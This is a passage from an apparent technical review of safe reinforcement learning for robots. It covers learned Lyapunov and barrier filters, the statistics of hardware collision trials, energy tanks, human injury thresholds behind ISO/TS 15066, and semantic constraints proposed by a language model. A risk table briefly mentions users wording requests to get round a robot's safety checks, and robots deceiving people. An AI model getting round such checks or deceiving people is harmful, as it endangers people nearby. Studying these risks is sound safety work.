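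They attribute this to V adapting to whichever policy produces its training data. The filter then resists departures from that policy, including improvements, so a new reward has little effect. They recommend retraining V from scratch when the task changes. Their evidence is only one fresh run and a set of resumed runs, so a poor checkpoint could also explain the difference.

In a companion paper, *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026), the same two researchers attribute the 70% rate to training the policy and the filter as adversaries. They propose a policy that sets the controller's gains instead of adding torque, and prove that the filter is never active at the ideal optimum. This follows almost directly from the definition of the optimum, which must satisfy the filter's condition at all times and so leaves nothing to correct.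 The same argument would apply to a policy that chooses torques, and it does not show that training will reach the optimum.

After fresh training, the tracking error on the Panda was 1.7% higher than that of a classical controller with an exact model, and after resumed training it was about 10% to 15% higher. When the filter intervenes often, the arm's stability depends heavily on an unverified V, though this does not necessarily make the filter unsafe.

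### Runs without violations

Suppose a policy reaches its target from all 100 test starts and V never rises. With 1,000-step runs, the test includes 100,000 transitions, but most come from the same small area. In Zhang and colleagues' pendulum tests, successful runs spent about 96% of their steps within 0.2 of the target. With only 100 independent starts, a policy that fails from 3% of starts would pass such a test about one time in 20.

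As with Long and colleagues' sampled tests, more runs would tighten that estimate but could not rule out a small region of failure. They also would not show what happens after the last recorded step. The learned Lyapunov function V provides little independent assurance, because training fits it to make the observed paths look stable.

Comparisons between algorithms also depend on the simulator. SAC never reached the target on Zhang and colleagues' quadrotor task but had the highest return on all four of Kushwaha and Biron's tasks. PPO and POLYC also failed on Zhang and colleagues' task but learned to fly Gill and Constantiescu's quadrotor. A large lead over a failing baseline may partly reflect the settings chosen for that baseline.

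### The case for improvement without proof

Zhang and colleagues argue that formal methods become impractical for large, unknown systems, while ordinary reinforcement learning needs extensive exploration to find stable behaviour. A Lyapunov critic guides the policy toward actions that bring the system closer to its target, even if the critic is slightly wrong. For a quadrotor with 13 state variables and no usable model, the realistic alternative may be another policy without a stability proof, in which case the one that fails less often in tests is the better choice. Zhang and colleagues also plan to combine their method with formal verification, which could start from a trained V.

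This is a good argument for using these critics in training, provided that engineers judge the resulting policy by its measured failures rather than by the theorem that inspired it. The argument is weaker where a classical controller already works. The Slotine–Li law, for example, is proven stable for rigid arms whose equations have a known form, and it tracked more accurately than the learned controller in 13 of the 16 conditions.

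## Robot trials of collision avoidance

Almost all the learned controllers in the previous section ran only in simulation. On a physical robot, wheels slip, sensors misread distances and commands take effect late, and a simulator may model any of these inaccurately. A hardware trial exposes the policy to all of them at once, but researchers can rarely carry out more than a few dozen runs.

### A budget for collisions

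In 2019, Chow and colleagues tested their Lyapunov method for keeping expected harm within a limit in simulation before trying it on a robot. A two-legged runner earned reward for running, but on average it could exceed a speed limit on only 50 of its 200 steps. A point robot had to run in a wide circle while leaving a narrow strip for no more than 7 of 65 steps. In two other tasks, a point robot and a four-legged "ant" collected apples among bombs, with a limit on the bombs they touched.

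Over ten training runs per task, the Lyapunov learners soon brought average harm below the limit. Algorithms without a constraint exceeded the limit, and the Lagrangian learner fluctuated around it. In one version of the circle task, the Lagrangian learner received much more reward than the Lyapunov learners but broke the limit more often.

In the next task, navigation, a simulated wheeled robot had to get within 30 centimetres of a goal 5 to 10 metres away, without a map. It sensed obstacles by lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The policy received 64 lidar readings covering a 220-degree field of view up to a range of 5 metres, along with the goal's position relative to the robot and how fast that position was changing. Five times a second, it chose a forward speed and a turning speed. The simulator added random noise to the readings and the commands.

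Harm accumulated only on steps when the lidar showed an obstacle within a set impact radius, and each step's harm was proportional to the robot's speed. Brushing against a wall therefore used less of the harm budget per step than ramming it. Chow and colleagues call the total harm "impact energy", but kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. The Fetch robot they later used weighs 150 kilograms, so it carries about 284 joules at its top speed of 7 km/h and about 3 joules at a tenth of that speed. Ten steps of contact at the lower speed use as much of the budget as one step at top speed, although the robot has 100 times as much kinetic energy at top speed.

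The budget was 100, but its physical meaning is unclear. The published formula divides each step's harm by the 100 steps in an episode, so the total could not come close to 100 at the Fetch's speeds. The experiments apparently used a different scale.

A run succeeded if the robot reached the goal before using up the budget. The Lyapunov learners succeeded more often than the others, and the Lagrangian policy tended to zigzag and collide more. Yet average harm settled above 100 for every algorithm. Chow and colleagues blame errors in the networks' estimates and the randomness of the task, and suggest that the budget may have been too strict. The final policies were not feasible, so the theorem did not cover them. Chow, Nachum and colleagues write in the 2020 conference version, *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, that the algorithms have "no provable safety guarantee".

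The robots trained in a 22 by 18 metre space based on a real office plan. To test generalisation, the researchers moved the policies to a 60 by 47 metre space, about seven times the area, with goals up to 15 metres away. Success rates fell with distance for every method, but the Lyapunov policies still succeeded more often than the others and did less harm.

### The Fetch robot in an office

Chow and colleagues then ran one of the Lyapunov policies, the version that corrects each action, on a physical Fetch robot in a working office. The robot completed five repetitions of 12 navigation tasks, travelling about 500 metres through narrow corridors and around people walking by. They report that it robustly avoided fixed obstacles and people, but they give no count of contacts or near misses.

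The robot wobbled as it drove, which it had not done in simulation. Chow and colleagues say the likely cause was wheels slipping on the floor, which training had not included. Several times, the robot found no clear path and stayed where it was instead of squeezing past an obstacle. They describe this as the safety behaviour they wanted.

The harm score may help explain the stops, since a stationary robot scores no harm even if someone walks into it. But the researchers ran no other policy on the robot. An unconstrained or Lagrangian policy might have stopped in the same places, so the trial cannot show that the Lyapunov constraint made the robot safer.

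### What 60 runs can show

Suppose that none of the 60 runs ended in a collision. If each run independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of 60 successes in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

Even with no collisions in the trial, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 5% per run. The result is therefore consistent with about five collisions a day for a robot that makes 100 such trips daily.

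| Runs, all without failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

*CORE-RL* (2026) applies the general version of this formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, to reinforcement learning policies. The bound also covers trials with failures. For example, one collision in 60 runs raises it to 7.7%. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) proves that the bound is valid whatever the true failure rate is, and notes that no non-randomised method can improve on it. Better statistical methods therefore cannot tighten the bound much when the only data are 60 results recorded as success or failure.

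The bound assumes that the runs are independent, which is doubtful here because the robot repeated the same 12 tasks. If a policy that succeeds at a task once always succeeds at it, the four repetitions add no evidence, so the trial amounts to 12 runs and the bound is 22%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that robot trials may also be correlated through a shared set-up or operator, and that such bounds do not cover changed conditions. A second office with glass walls would need its own trial. Developers can also tune a system until it passes, which makes the final clean record weaker evidence than the formula implies. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) takes this possibility into account.

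Comparing two policies takes even more runs. According to *Physical AI*, telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one requires about 356 independent trials of each policy, for a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that evaluations in robot manipulation often stop at 10 to 60 trials, and proposes tests that use graded scores as well as success or failure. For collision avoidance, a graded score might be the smallest gap between the robot and a person, which would distinguish a near-collision from a run with a wide margin.

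### A humanoid trained with a filter and run without one

A barrier filter needs an accurate estimate of the robot's state whenever the robot moves. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use the filter only in training and hope the policy learns to do without it.

For obstacle avoidance, the barrier function h is the gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle. The robot may close this gap at a speed of at most kh, where k is a constant. In the simplest version of the method, whenever the policy proposes a faster approach during training, the filter reduces the speed to the limit and the policy pays a penalty:

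(limit − proposed approach speed) + exp(−|v − v_safe|²/σ²) − 1

v is the proposed velocity, v_safe is the filtered velocity, and σ sets how quickly the second part of the penalty grows. With k = 1 per second and a gap of 0.5 metres, the limit is 0.5 m/s. If the policy proposes moving straight toward the obstacle at 0.8 m/s and σ is 0.5, the penalty is −0.3 − 0.3 = −0.6 before scaling. The filter prevents the collision, and the penalty trains the policy to propose a lower speed next time.

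The theorem concerns a point whose velocity the controller sets directly. If the controller always obeys the speed limit and time advances in steps of length Δt, then after n steps

h ≥ (1 − kΔt)ⁿ h₀ − μ/(kΔt)

where h₀ is the starting gap and μ bounds the error from treating h as linear over one step. The last term vanishes as the steps get shorter, so the filter designed for continuous time also works in a simulator with short steps. The proof requires a smooth h, whereas the distance to the nearest of several obstacles has a kink wherever two are equally close. More importantly, the proof assumes a controller that obeys the limit, and nobody has proved that the trained network does so once the filter is gone. Nor can a walking humanoid change its velocity instantly, as the point can.

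Yang and colleagues measured the effect of removing the filter by sending a simulated point robot through 1,000 random obstacle courses.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

Removing the filter from the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty raised failures from 10 to 73. When run without the filter, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy that had never had one, presumably because it had learned to rely on the filter's corrections. Most of the benefit without a filter came from the penalty. Adding the filter to penalty training gained only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. With random disturbances, the gain was larger (91.7% against 87.6%).

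*Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) repeated the comparison in simulation with up to 20 obstacles. With 20 obstacles, an ordinary policy collided in 19.4% of runs and a CBF-RL policy in 15.6%. Adding a filter reduced collisions to 10.8% for the ordinary policy and 9.8% for the CBF-RL policy. The review calls the barrier reward "safety-informed" but not "safety-critical" because it discourages unsafe actions without blocking them. It suggests that collisions still occurred with the filter because the robot's actuator limits can make it impossible to satisfy the conditions for several obstacles at once, and because the controller acts only at intervals.

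The hardware trials used a Unitree G1, whose policy controlled 12 leg joints. A depth camera located obstacles, which the software treated as cylinders. When the operator's command would have sent the robot into an obstacle, the policy changed the robot's velocity and avoided the collision without a filter. The robot also climbed stairs without a camera view of the steps. For this task, h was the distance from the moving foot to the next riser. On steps 30 centimetres high, the robot caught its feet and stumbled when its policy was trained without the barrier terms. With the CBF-RL policy, it climbed up and down these steps, and it also climbed two kinds of concrete stairs outdoors.

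Yang and colleagues don't report how many hardware runs they made or how many failed, so the trials show only that the method can work on a humanoid. They argue for removing the filter mainly because errors in the estimated state make it hard to use on hardware, while a policy trained on noisy observations can learn to tolerate such errors. That is plausible, but they did not compare the G1 with and without a filter, and the filter reduced failures in both sets of simulations.

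### Contraction on three kinds of robot

A robot can also avoid fixed obstacles by following a planned path that leaves enough clearance. Proving safety then requires a bound on how far the robot strays from the path. Contraction means that the distance between neighbouring trajectories of the closed loop shrinks over time. For example, suppose a system halves its state at each step and then adds a command. The gap between two copies that receive the same commands halves at every step, even if the copies never settle.

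In the general theory, a matrix M(x) defines the distance at each state. If δ is a small gap between two paths, δᵀMδ serves as a Lyapunov function for the gap. When it falls at a rate of at least 2λ times its value,

|δ(t)| ≤ √(m₂/m₁) e^(−λt) |δ(0)|

where m₁ and m₂ are the lowest and highest values that δᵀMδ can take for a gap of length 1. Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, aimed for λ = 0.5 per second, m₁ = 0.1 and m₂ = 10. The bound then allows an initial error of 5 centimetres to grow to as much as 50, and guarantees that it is back below 5 only after 4.6 seconds. The planned path would need at least 50 centimetres of clearance.

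Cho and colleagues' algorithm, CARL, trains one network to supply M, using a model of the dynamics learned from data, and another to act as the policy. The policy's reward is 1/(1 + δᵀMδ), where δ is now the robot's deviation from the path. By the theorem, if some policy contracts in this sense, the optimal policy drives the error to zero for any discount factor between 0 and 1. A second theorem guarantees exponential convergence, but only if the discount factor is below e^(2λ̃Δt) − 1, where λ̃ is less than λ. With λ = 0.5 and ten decisions per second, the discount factor would have to be below 0.11. Cho and colleagues used 0.99, so the second theorem does not cover their experiments. Both theorems also assume that the policy is optimal.

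The trials used a wheeled TurtleBot3, a drone with flapping wings and a six-legged Jethexa with 18 joints. For each robot, Cho and colleagues recorded 26 paths and held one back for testing. They then tested each policy on that path from five starting positions, while overhead cameras tracked the robot. The competing policies came from ordinary PPO and from C3M, an earlier method that learns a contracting policy without reinforcement learning.

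CARL had the lowest tracking error on all three robots. On the TurtleBot3, C3M failed to follow the path and PPO jittered. On the drone, every method had large errors, but C3M and PPO flew out of the permitted area more often than CARL, which ended those flights early. Several C3M runs on the Jethexa diverged. With five runs per policy, even five successes would leave an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate. The trials had no obstacles, so they test how well path tracking transfers to hardware, which is only one part of collision avoidance.

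### Causes of failure on hardware

The three sets of trials exposed the robots to different problems.

| Source of error | Fetch | Unitree G1 | CARL robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Onboard lidar | Depth camera for obstacles, none for stairs | External cameras track the robot |
| Delay | 5 decisions per second | 50 decisions per second | 10 or 20 decisions per second; late thrust readings on the drone |
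| Slip and friction | Wobble, probably from wheel slip | Stairs of varying roughness | TurtleBot3 slower than commanded |
| Moving obstacles | People walking by | None reported | None |

Wheel slip is easier to handle if engineers measure it before training. The TurtleBot3 moved at about 82% of its commanded speed and turned at about 68% of its commanded rate. Cho and colleagues attribute these shortfalls to friction and delay, and included them in the simulator. The Fetch's simulator instead added random noise, which partly cancels out over many steps. Over 25 steps, independent errors of size 0.1 typically add up to about 0.5, while a constant error of 0.1 adds up to 2.5. A policy trained only on random noise may therefore be poorly prepared for wheels that consistently slip.

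Delay matters more at higher speeds. At 7 km/h, the Fetch moves 39 centimetres between decisions. If someone walks towards it at 1.4 m/s, the gap closes by 67 centimetres in that time, so the lidar's 5-metre range allows about seven decisions before they meet. On the drone, thrust readings arrived so late that Cho and colleagues calculated the thrust from past commands instead.

**Sensing error** hardly affected the CARL robots' position measurements, because they came from external cameras. An office robot has no such cameras. The Fetch's lidar did not cover the 140 degrees behind it, and the G1 depended on software that reduced each obstacle to a cylinder. If that software places an obstacle 20 centimetres too far away, the robot will come too close to it with either a filter or a policy.

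Moving obstacles are a problem even with perfect sensors. The Fetch policy received only the latest lidar readings, which are the same whether a person is standing still or walking. The G1's barrier condition includes the robot's velocity but not the obstacle's. At a gap of 0.5 metres with k = 1, it lets the robot approach at 0.5 m/s. If a person also walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the gap closes at 1.5 m/s, three times the rate the condition is meant to allow. *DODGER* (2026) trains navigation policies with a barrier function designed for moving obstacles, also without a filter at run time. People in an office also step aside for a 150-kilogram robot, so they may have done some of the avoiding in the Fetch trial.

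## Energy limits and injury data

The robots in the previous section had to avoid contact, but a robot that plugs in a connector or shares a workbench has to touch things. Contact makes the closed loop harder to model because the loop then includes an object whose stiffness and friction are usually unknown. Stored energy is a useful Lyapunov function for such systems because it follows from the arm's mechanics and the proof requires few assumptions about the object.

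### Passivity

Many robot arms run a controller that makes the hand behave like a mass on a damped spring. Let x be the hand's displacement from its reference position, v its velocity and F the contact force. If the controller imitates a mass m, damping D and stiffness K, then

m dv/dt + Dv + Kx = F

The stored energy is V = ½mv² + ½Kx². It is zero when the hand rests at the reference position and positive otherwise. Multiplying the equation by v gives its rate of change:

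dV/dt = Fv − Dv²

When the hand touches nothing, F is zero and V never rises. LaSalle's theorem then gives convergence, as it does for the pendulum with friction. During contact, Fv is the power the object supplies to the hand, so V can rise by no more than the energy the hand receives. Such a system is called passive, meaning that it gives out no more energy than it held at the start plus what it has received.

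If the object is also passive, like a wall or a box, any energy one side gains through contact comes from the other, and the total cannot rise. This holds for both hard and soft objects, but not for a person who pushes back, because muscles add energy.

Khader, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Deep Energy Shaping Policies for Stability-Guaranteed Manipulation*, built passivity into the structure of the policy network, so that training could change the shape of the stored energy without invalidating the stability proof. Their robot learned to insert a peg into a hole. They believe this was the first use of deep reinforcement learning with a stability guarantee on a real robot arm.

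### Energy tanks

A policy that can change the stiffness K during a movement can break passivity. Suppose it raises K from 300 to 1,000 newtons per metre while the spring is stretched by 3 centimetres. The stored energy rises by ½ × 700 × 0.03² = 0.315 joules, none of it supplied through contact. If the policy lowers K again when x = 0, where the change removes no stored energy, it can repeat the cycle and add energy without limit.

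An energy tank prevents this. The tank is a number in the controller's software that represents a reserve of energy. Changes that add energy to the arm drain the tank, and in many versions the energy lost to damping refills it. When the tank is empty, the controller blocks any change that would add energy. A tank that starts with 6 joules and never refills would allow 19 of the stiffness changes above.

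Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* that a tank can make any control input passive, which suits a learned policy that nobody can analyse. They tested the combination only in simulation. In *PaCo-VLA*, Cao, Li and You (2026) prove a version of this passivity property for controllers that update at fixed intervals. In each interval, the total energy stored in the arm and tank can rise by no more than the energy received through contact, plus a small numerical error. Like Perkins and Barto's descent theorem, the result does not depend on how the learner chooses its actions. It assumes that the arm's displacement and speed stay within set ranges.

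### Tanks on real robots

Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, trained policies to find the way out of a maze by touch. All but one trained under limits on the energy tank and on how fast energy could leave it. They left the filter off during training, because it would hide the policy's mistakes, and switched it on afterwards. Yang and colleagues trained their humanoid with a filter and removed it afterwards.

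In simulation without the filter, the policy trained without energy limits consistently drew energy too fast, although it had solved the maze in every test that ignored energy. With the filter, no policy broke an energy limit. Training under the limits still reduced energy use. But a strict combination of both limits lowered the average success rate in tests to 62%, and results varied widely between training runs.

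Each policy then made three runs on a physical Franka Panda arm. The policies trained with energy limits finished every run. The other policy failed once because it pressed too hard at a bend, even though the filter kept it passive. At 95% confidence, three successes in three runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%, so three runs each are too few to rank the policies.

Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, scale down each command to respect a power limit and a fixed energy budget, called an energy tank. In a real maze, a policy that shaped whole trajectories succeeded in 89% of runs, against 60% for one that chose a velocity at every step. Both policies used the tank, so the gain came from smoother commands. Measured power exceeded the limit 2.3% and 3.1% of the time for the two policies,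 probably because the scaling uses the commanded force rather than the actual one. The published update rule only drains the tank, so a long task can exhaust it, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed budget can be too cautious.

Cao and colleagues applied their energy tank to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. The model learned from demonstrations, not rewards. It seated a connector in 27 of 30 real trials, compared with 18 for a controller with an energy tank but no such model. Neither controller reached the force thresholds in any trial.

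Passivity alone does not explain that clean record. In 192 simulated trials, the same system never violated the passivity condition, yet it exceeded the force or torque limits in about 5% of them. Cao and colleagues state that passivity does not limit peak force; even a hammer in mid-swing can be passive. They add a separate monitor that stops the arm when the sideways force reaches 25 newtons.

### From energy to a speed limit

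Protecting a person requires a limit on the energy of a single impact. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive this limit by modelling the impact as a collision between two masses with a spring between them. Let m now be the robot's effective mass, which is the inertia felt at the point of contact and depends on the arm's posture and the direction of impact. Let M be the effective mass of the body part and v the relative speed.

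At the moment of greatest compression, both masses move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that speed is mv/(m + M). The kinetic energy has fallen from ½mv² to ½m²v²/(m + M), and the difference has gone into the tissue:

E = ½ × mM/(m + M) × v²

If the tissue acts like a spring of stiffness k, the peak force F satisfies E = F²/(2k). A force limit therefore gives an energy limit, and an energy limit gives a speed limit:

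v_max = √(2E_max(m + M)/(mM))

In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues calculated an effective mass of 4.261 kilograms for their robot arm in one posture. For a hand, they used a mass of 0.6 kilograms and an energy limit of 0.49 joules from the final draft of the 2025 robot safety standard. The reduced mass of the arm and hand is 4.261 × 0.6/(4.261 + 0.6) = 0.526 kilograms, so the speed limit is √(2 × 0.49/0.526) = 1.37 m/s.

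That figure applies only if the hand can move away. If the robot traps it against a table, M is effectively infinite and all of the arm's energy goes into the hand. Clamping and squeezing are the most common injuries from industrial robots, according to *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*.

| Contact with this arm | Energy limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
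| Free hand, blunt surface | 0.49 J | 1.37 m/s |
| Trapped hand, blunt surface | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Trapped head, blunt blow to the face | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Trapped hand, sharp edge | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |

The draft standard also has a simpler rule that any contact below 0.25 m/s counts as safe. At that speed the arm carries 0.13 joules, which is above the limit for a trapped head.

The tanks described above are far too large to enforce these limits, since six joules is 12 times the limit for a hand. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) instead sizes the tank so that the arm's kinetic energy can never exceed the permitted amount. With a limit of 0.49 joules, the arm above could never move faster than 0.48 m/s in that posture, even with nobody nearby.

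Limiting the robot's own speed cannot keep every collision within the energy limits, because the energy depends on v, the relative speed of the robot and the person. A hand that swings into a stationary robot arm at 1.6 m/s receives 0.67 joules, which exceeds the limit for a hand. Zanella and colleagues ask how a robot could remain "safe" in such a case, and give it as an example of safety becoming a philosophical problem.

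### The experiments behind the limits

The limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. It lists maximum forces and pressures for different parts of the body. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, the specification permits unintended contact up to the onset of pain but does not permit even slight injury.

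Part of the data comes from an experiment at the University of Mainz, which the German accident insurers' association DGUV summarises in *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. A machine pressed a probe with steadily rising force against 29 sites on the bodies of 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, to find the lowest pressure that caused each person pain. Thresholds varied widely. At the tip of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons, but a tenth of people felt pain at 35 newtons or less and another tenth felt none below 102. The 12,047 measurements caused 16 small bruises. DGUV concludes that the thresholds are a safe limit for clamping healthy people, but warns against applying them to sick people.

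The probe pressed slowly, but a collision lasts a fraction of a second, so ISO/TS 15066 allows at least twice the force for contacts shorter than half a second. *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* (Behrens and Zimmermann, 2021) describes the existing limits as preliminary, taken from a literature survey and not checked by experiment. It reports on later studies in which more than 100 people were struck with a pendulum or pinched, and derives new force limits and stiffness values.

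Putting their numbers into F²/(2k) gives energies that can be compared with the current limits. The calculation omits the soft first few millimetres of tissue, which would add at most 0.1 joules.

| Body part | Current energy limit | New force limit | New stiffness | Energy implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the hand | 0.49 J | 250 N | 48 N/mm | 0.65 J |
| Forearm muscle | 1.3 J | 170 N | 20.9 N/mm | 0.69 J |
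| Upper arm (deltoid) | 1.5 J | 130 N | 10.8 N/mm | 0.78 J |
| Chest muscle | 1.6 J | 120 N | 9.0 N/mm | 0.80 J |
| Face (jaw muscle) | 0.11 J | 70 N | 16.0 N/mm | 0.15 J |

Limits based on the new data would allow about a third more energy for the hand, but only about half as much for the arm and chest. Even these limits may not prevent pain, because they use the 75th percentile of the measured forces. If each force marks one person's pain threshold, about three in four people would feel pain at the limit.

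ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. Zanella and colleagues report that the revision adopted the contact limits of ISO/TS 15066 unchanged.

### Who and what the data leave out

All these participants were of working age, or close to it. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, repeated the slow-pressure test at 29 sites, but only on 40 healthy men. None of these studies included children or people well past retirement. This is consistent with the scope that ISO (2025) gives for the second part of ISO 10218, which excludes places open to the public or to non-working adults. A designer who uses the limits for a home robot is therefore applying them to people these studies did not test.

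The data also cover the head and neck poorly. The pendulum studies included the forehead, temple and jaw, but they measured force and deformation at the surface, which cannot reveal a brain injury. The researchers did not strike the neck muscle because of the health risk, so Behrens and Zimmermann estimated its values by adding 20% to those for the jaw.

Testing sharp tools on volunteers would be unethical, so researchers use pig tissue. Thumm and colleagues take their limits for edges and wedges from such experiments, assuming that human skin resembles the skin of a pig's dew claw. Those experiments showed that the ISO limits are too high to prevent skin damage when a sharp tool traps a body part. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) adds thresholds for shearing contact with the hand and fingers, also from pigs. None of these data cover the fear a robot can cause without touching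 anyone.

### A proven cap on contact energy

Thumm and colleagues combine the energy limits with a safety filter called SARA shield, which extends the shield in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022). The earlier shield stopped the robot before anyone could touch it.

At each control step, the shield plans one step of the intended motion followed by a braking manoeuvre. It computes everywhere each body part could reach in that time and everywhere the robot could occupy. If these regions overlap, it checks whether the robot could trap the body part against a surface or between two of its own links. It then compares the robot's kinetic energy with the limit for that body part, tool shape and type of contact. If the plan passes, the robot takes the intended step. Otherwise, it follows the last braking manoeuvre that passed. The robot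 starts at rest, which is safe, so a verified manoeuvre is always available, whatever the policy proposes.

The cap applies to all the energy behind the contact, not just the share that enters the tissue. For a free hand and the 4.261-kilogram arm, this is eight times stricter than the two-mass formula.

The proof assumes that

- a tracking system locates the person with a known maximum error and delay;
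- no body part approaches the robot faster than 1.6 m/s;
- the person does not actively move into a harmful contact;
- the robot follows its commands within a known error;
- the shield has a map of every surface that could trap someone.

It covers only the initial impact. A separate reaction scheme limits the squeezing force afterwards.

To measure how much this protection slows the robot, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing bench tasks such as stacking blocks and driving screws. They replayed the recordings beside a simulated robot and measured how much of its unshielded path the robot completed in the same time with the shield on.

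| Method (blunt tool) | Path completed | Proven safe under these assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% | Yes |
| Stop at the last moment before contact | 59.2% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m | 6.8% | Yes |

On a physical arm, the figures were 93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for stopping at the last moment. The robot followed a scripted pick-and-place motion in these tests. The proof would also cover a learned policy, but a policy that moves erratically might trigger the shield more often and complete less of its task.

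In collision tests, the arm struck a force gauge that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. It delivered five blows for each of four tool shapes and five body parts, and no measurement exceeded its limit. For free contacts, the arm struck a pendulum, which never swung high enough to indicate more energy than the cap. The pendulum test is weaker evidence because the height of the swing measures only the energy the pendulum kept as motion, while injuries come from the energy absorbed at the point of contact.

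### Certificates and certification

A mathematical certificate proves that contact energy stays below a limit if certain assumptions hold. A standards assessor also has to ask what happens when those assumptions fail. For example, the tracking system may lose track of a hand behind a shelf, a software fault may delay the braking command, or a worker may swap a blunt gripper for a blade without updating the energy table.

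*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218. The new edition covers functional safety in more detail, meaning whether protective functions still work when a component fails. It requires designers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, adds protection against unauthorised access to networked robots, and includes a table for checking a design against each requirement. It also divides robots into two classes, with a maximum-force test for Class I robots (ANSI, *ISO 10218-1:2025*).

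Zanella and colleagues explain that under the 2025 revision only an application can count as collaborative, not a robot. An arm therefore needs a new assessment if it moves from packing sponges to cutting sheet metal, even if it keeps the same proven controller.

Thumm and colleagues call their method certifiable because the proof accounts for delays and measurement errors. But in their tests with the force gauge, they entered the position of the imaginary body part by hand. The tests therefore support the energy calculation but not the tracking system, which an assessor would still have to examine because the whole proof depends on it.

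## Tests of safety that depends on context and meaning

A household robot can measure speed, distance and contact energy, keep each within its limit, and still ruin a laptop by carrying an open cup of water over it. The same movement with a dry sponge is harmless. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses these two cases to explain constraints that depend on what objects are. Semantic safety is safety that depends on what objects and situations mean as well as on positions and speeds.

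### What a proof needs in advance

To prove a Lyapunov or barrier condition, someone must first define the state, the dynamics and the set of bad states. If the state consists of the arm's joint angles and speeds, the arm can pass through the same states with the cup as with the sponge. A barrier function then has the same values along both paths, so it must allow both movements or forbid both.

Adding variables for the object in the gripper and the object below it distinguishes these two cases. But the danger also depends on whether the cup has a lid, and whether the laptop is broken and due to be recycled. Each new variable needs a sensor and a rule for how it changes. A proof that leaves out a relevant variable can still be mathematically correct, so checking the proof won't expose the omission.

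Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, survey the risks of robots that accept open-ended instructions:

| Risk | Source of the harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical hazard | Unsafe physical states | The robot falls or hits someone |
| Semantic hazard | What objects are and how people use them | The robot hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old |
| Misalignment | Behaviour that people would not want, even though the user means well | The robot crushes a bag of crisps while picking it up |
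| Adversarial actors | Someone who misuses or attacks the robot | A user words a request to get round the robot's safety checks |

Misalignment also covers offensive gestures, deception and behaviour that makes people feel unsafe. Adversarial actors include hackers and people who use a robot's cameras to spy.

Sinha and colleagues say the older methods provide strong assurances of physical safety, because engineers can define physical safety as avoiding a set of physical states. They say this approach often falls short for semantic safety because it is extremely difficult to define a state that captures both the physics and the meaning of a scene as it changes, and because nobody can list all the unusual situations that common sense rules out.

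They treat physical and semantic safety as two ends of a spectrum. Towards the semantic end, judgements depend more on context and harm takes longer to appear. A collision causes damage immediately, while a blanket left on a heater may catch fire long after the robot has gone. They leave open whether one set of methods can cover the whole spectrum or whether each end needs its own.

### Constraints proposed by a language model

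Brunke and colleagues tried to join the two ends by having a language model propose constraints and a barrier filter enforce them. Their software builds a three-dimensional map from camera images and labels each object. It then asks GPT-4o, a 2024 model, about each object in the scene, given what the robot is holding. The answers produce three kinds of constraint:

- **Forbidden regions.** For a cup of water and a laptop, the region covers the laptop and the space above it, up to the limit of the robot's reach.
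- **Caution.** Near some objects, the filter lets the barrier function h fall more slowly. In one test, the limit on its rate of fall changed from h² to h²/4.
- **Orientation.** The robot should keep a cup upright. The filter penalises tilting but does not forbid it.

Operators steered a real robot arm through 40 runs with each filter setting. Without a filter, the arm broke a constraint in 11% to 70% of time steps, depending on the scene and the object it held. With a filter that enforced only collision constraints and the arm's own limits, it broke a constraint in up to 65% of time steps. With the full filter, it broke none. In kitchen tests with learned policies, the full filter also kept a metal cup out of a microwave and a spray can off a stove.

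The figure of zero violations covers only constraints that the system had set for itself. If GPT-4o had not mentioned the laptop, a run with water directly above the laptop would have counted as safe.
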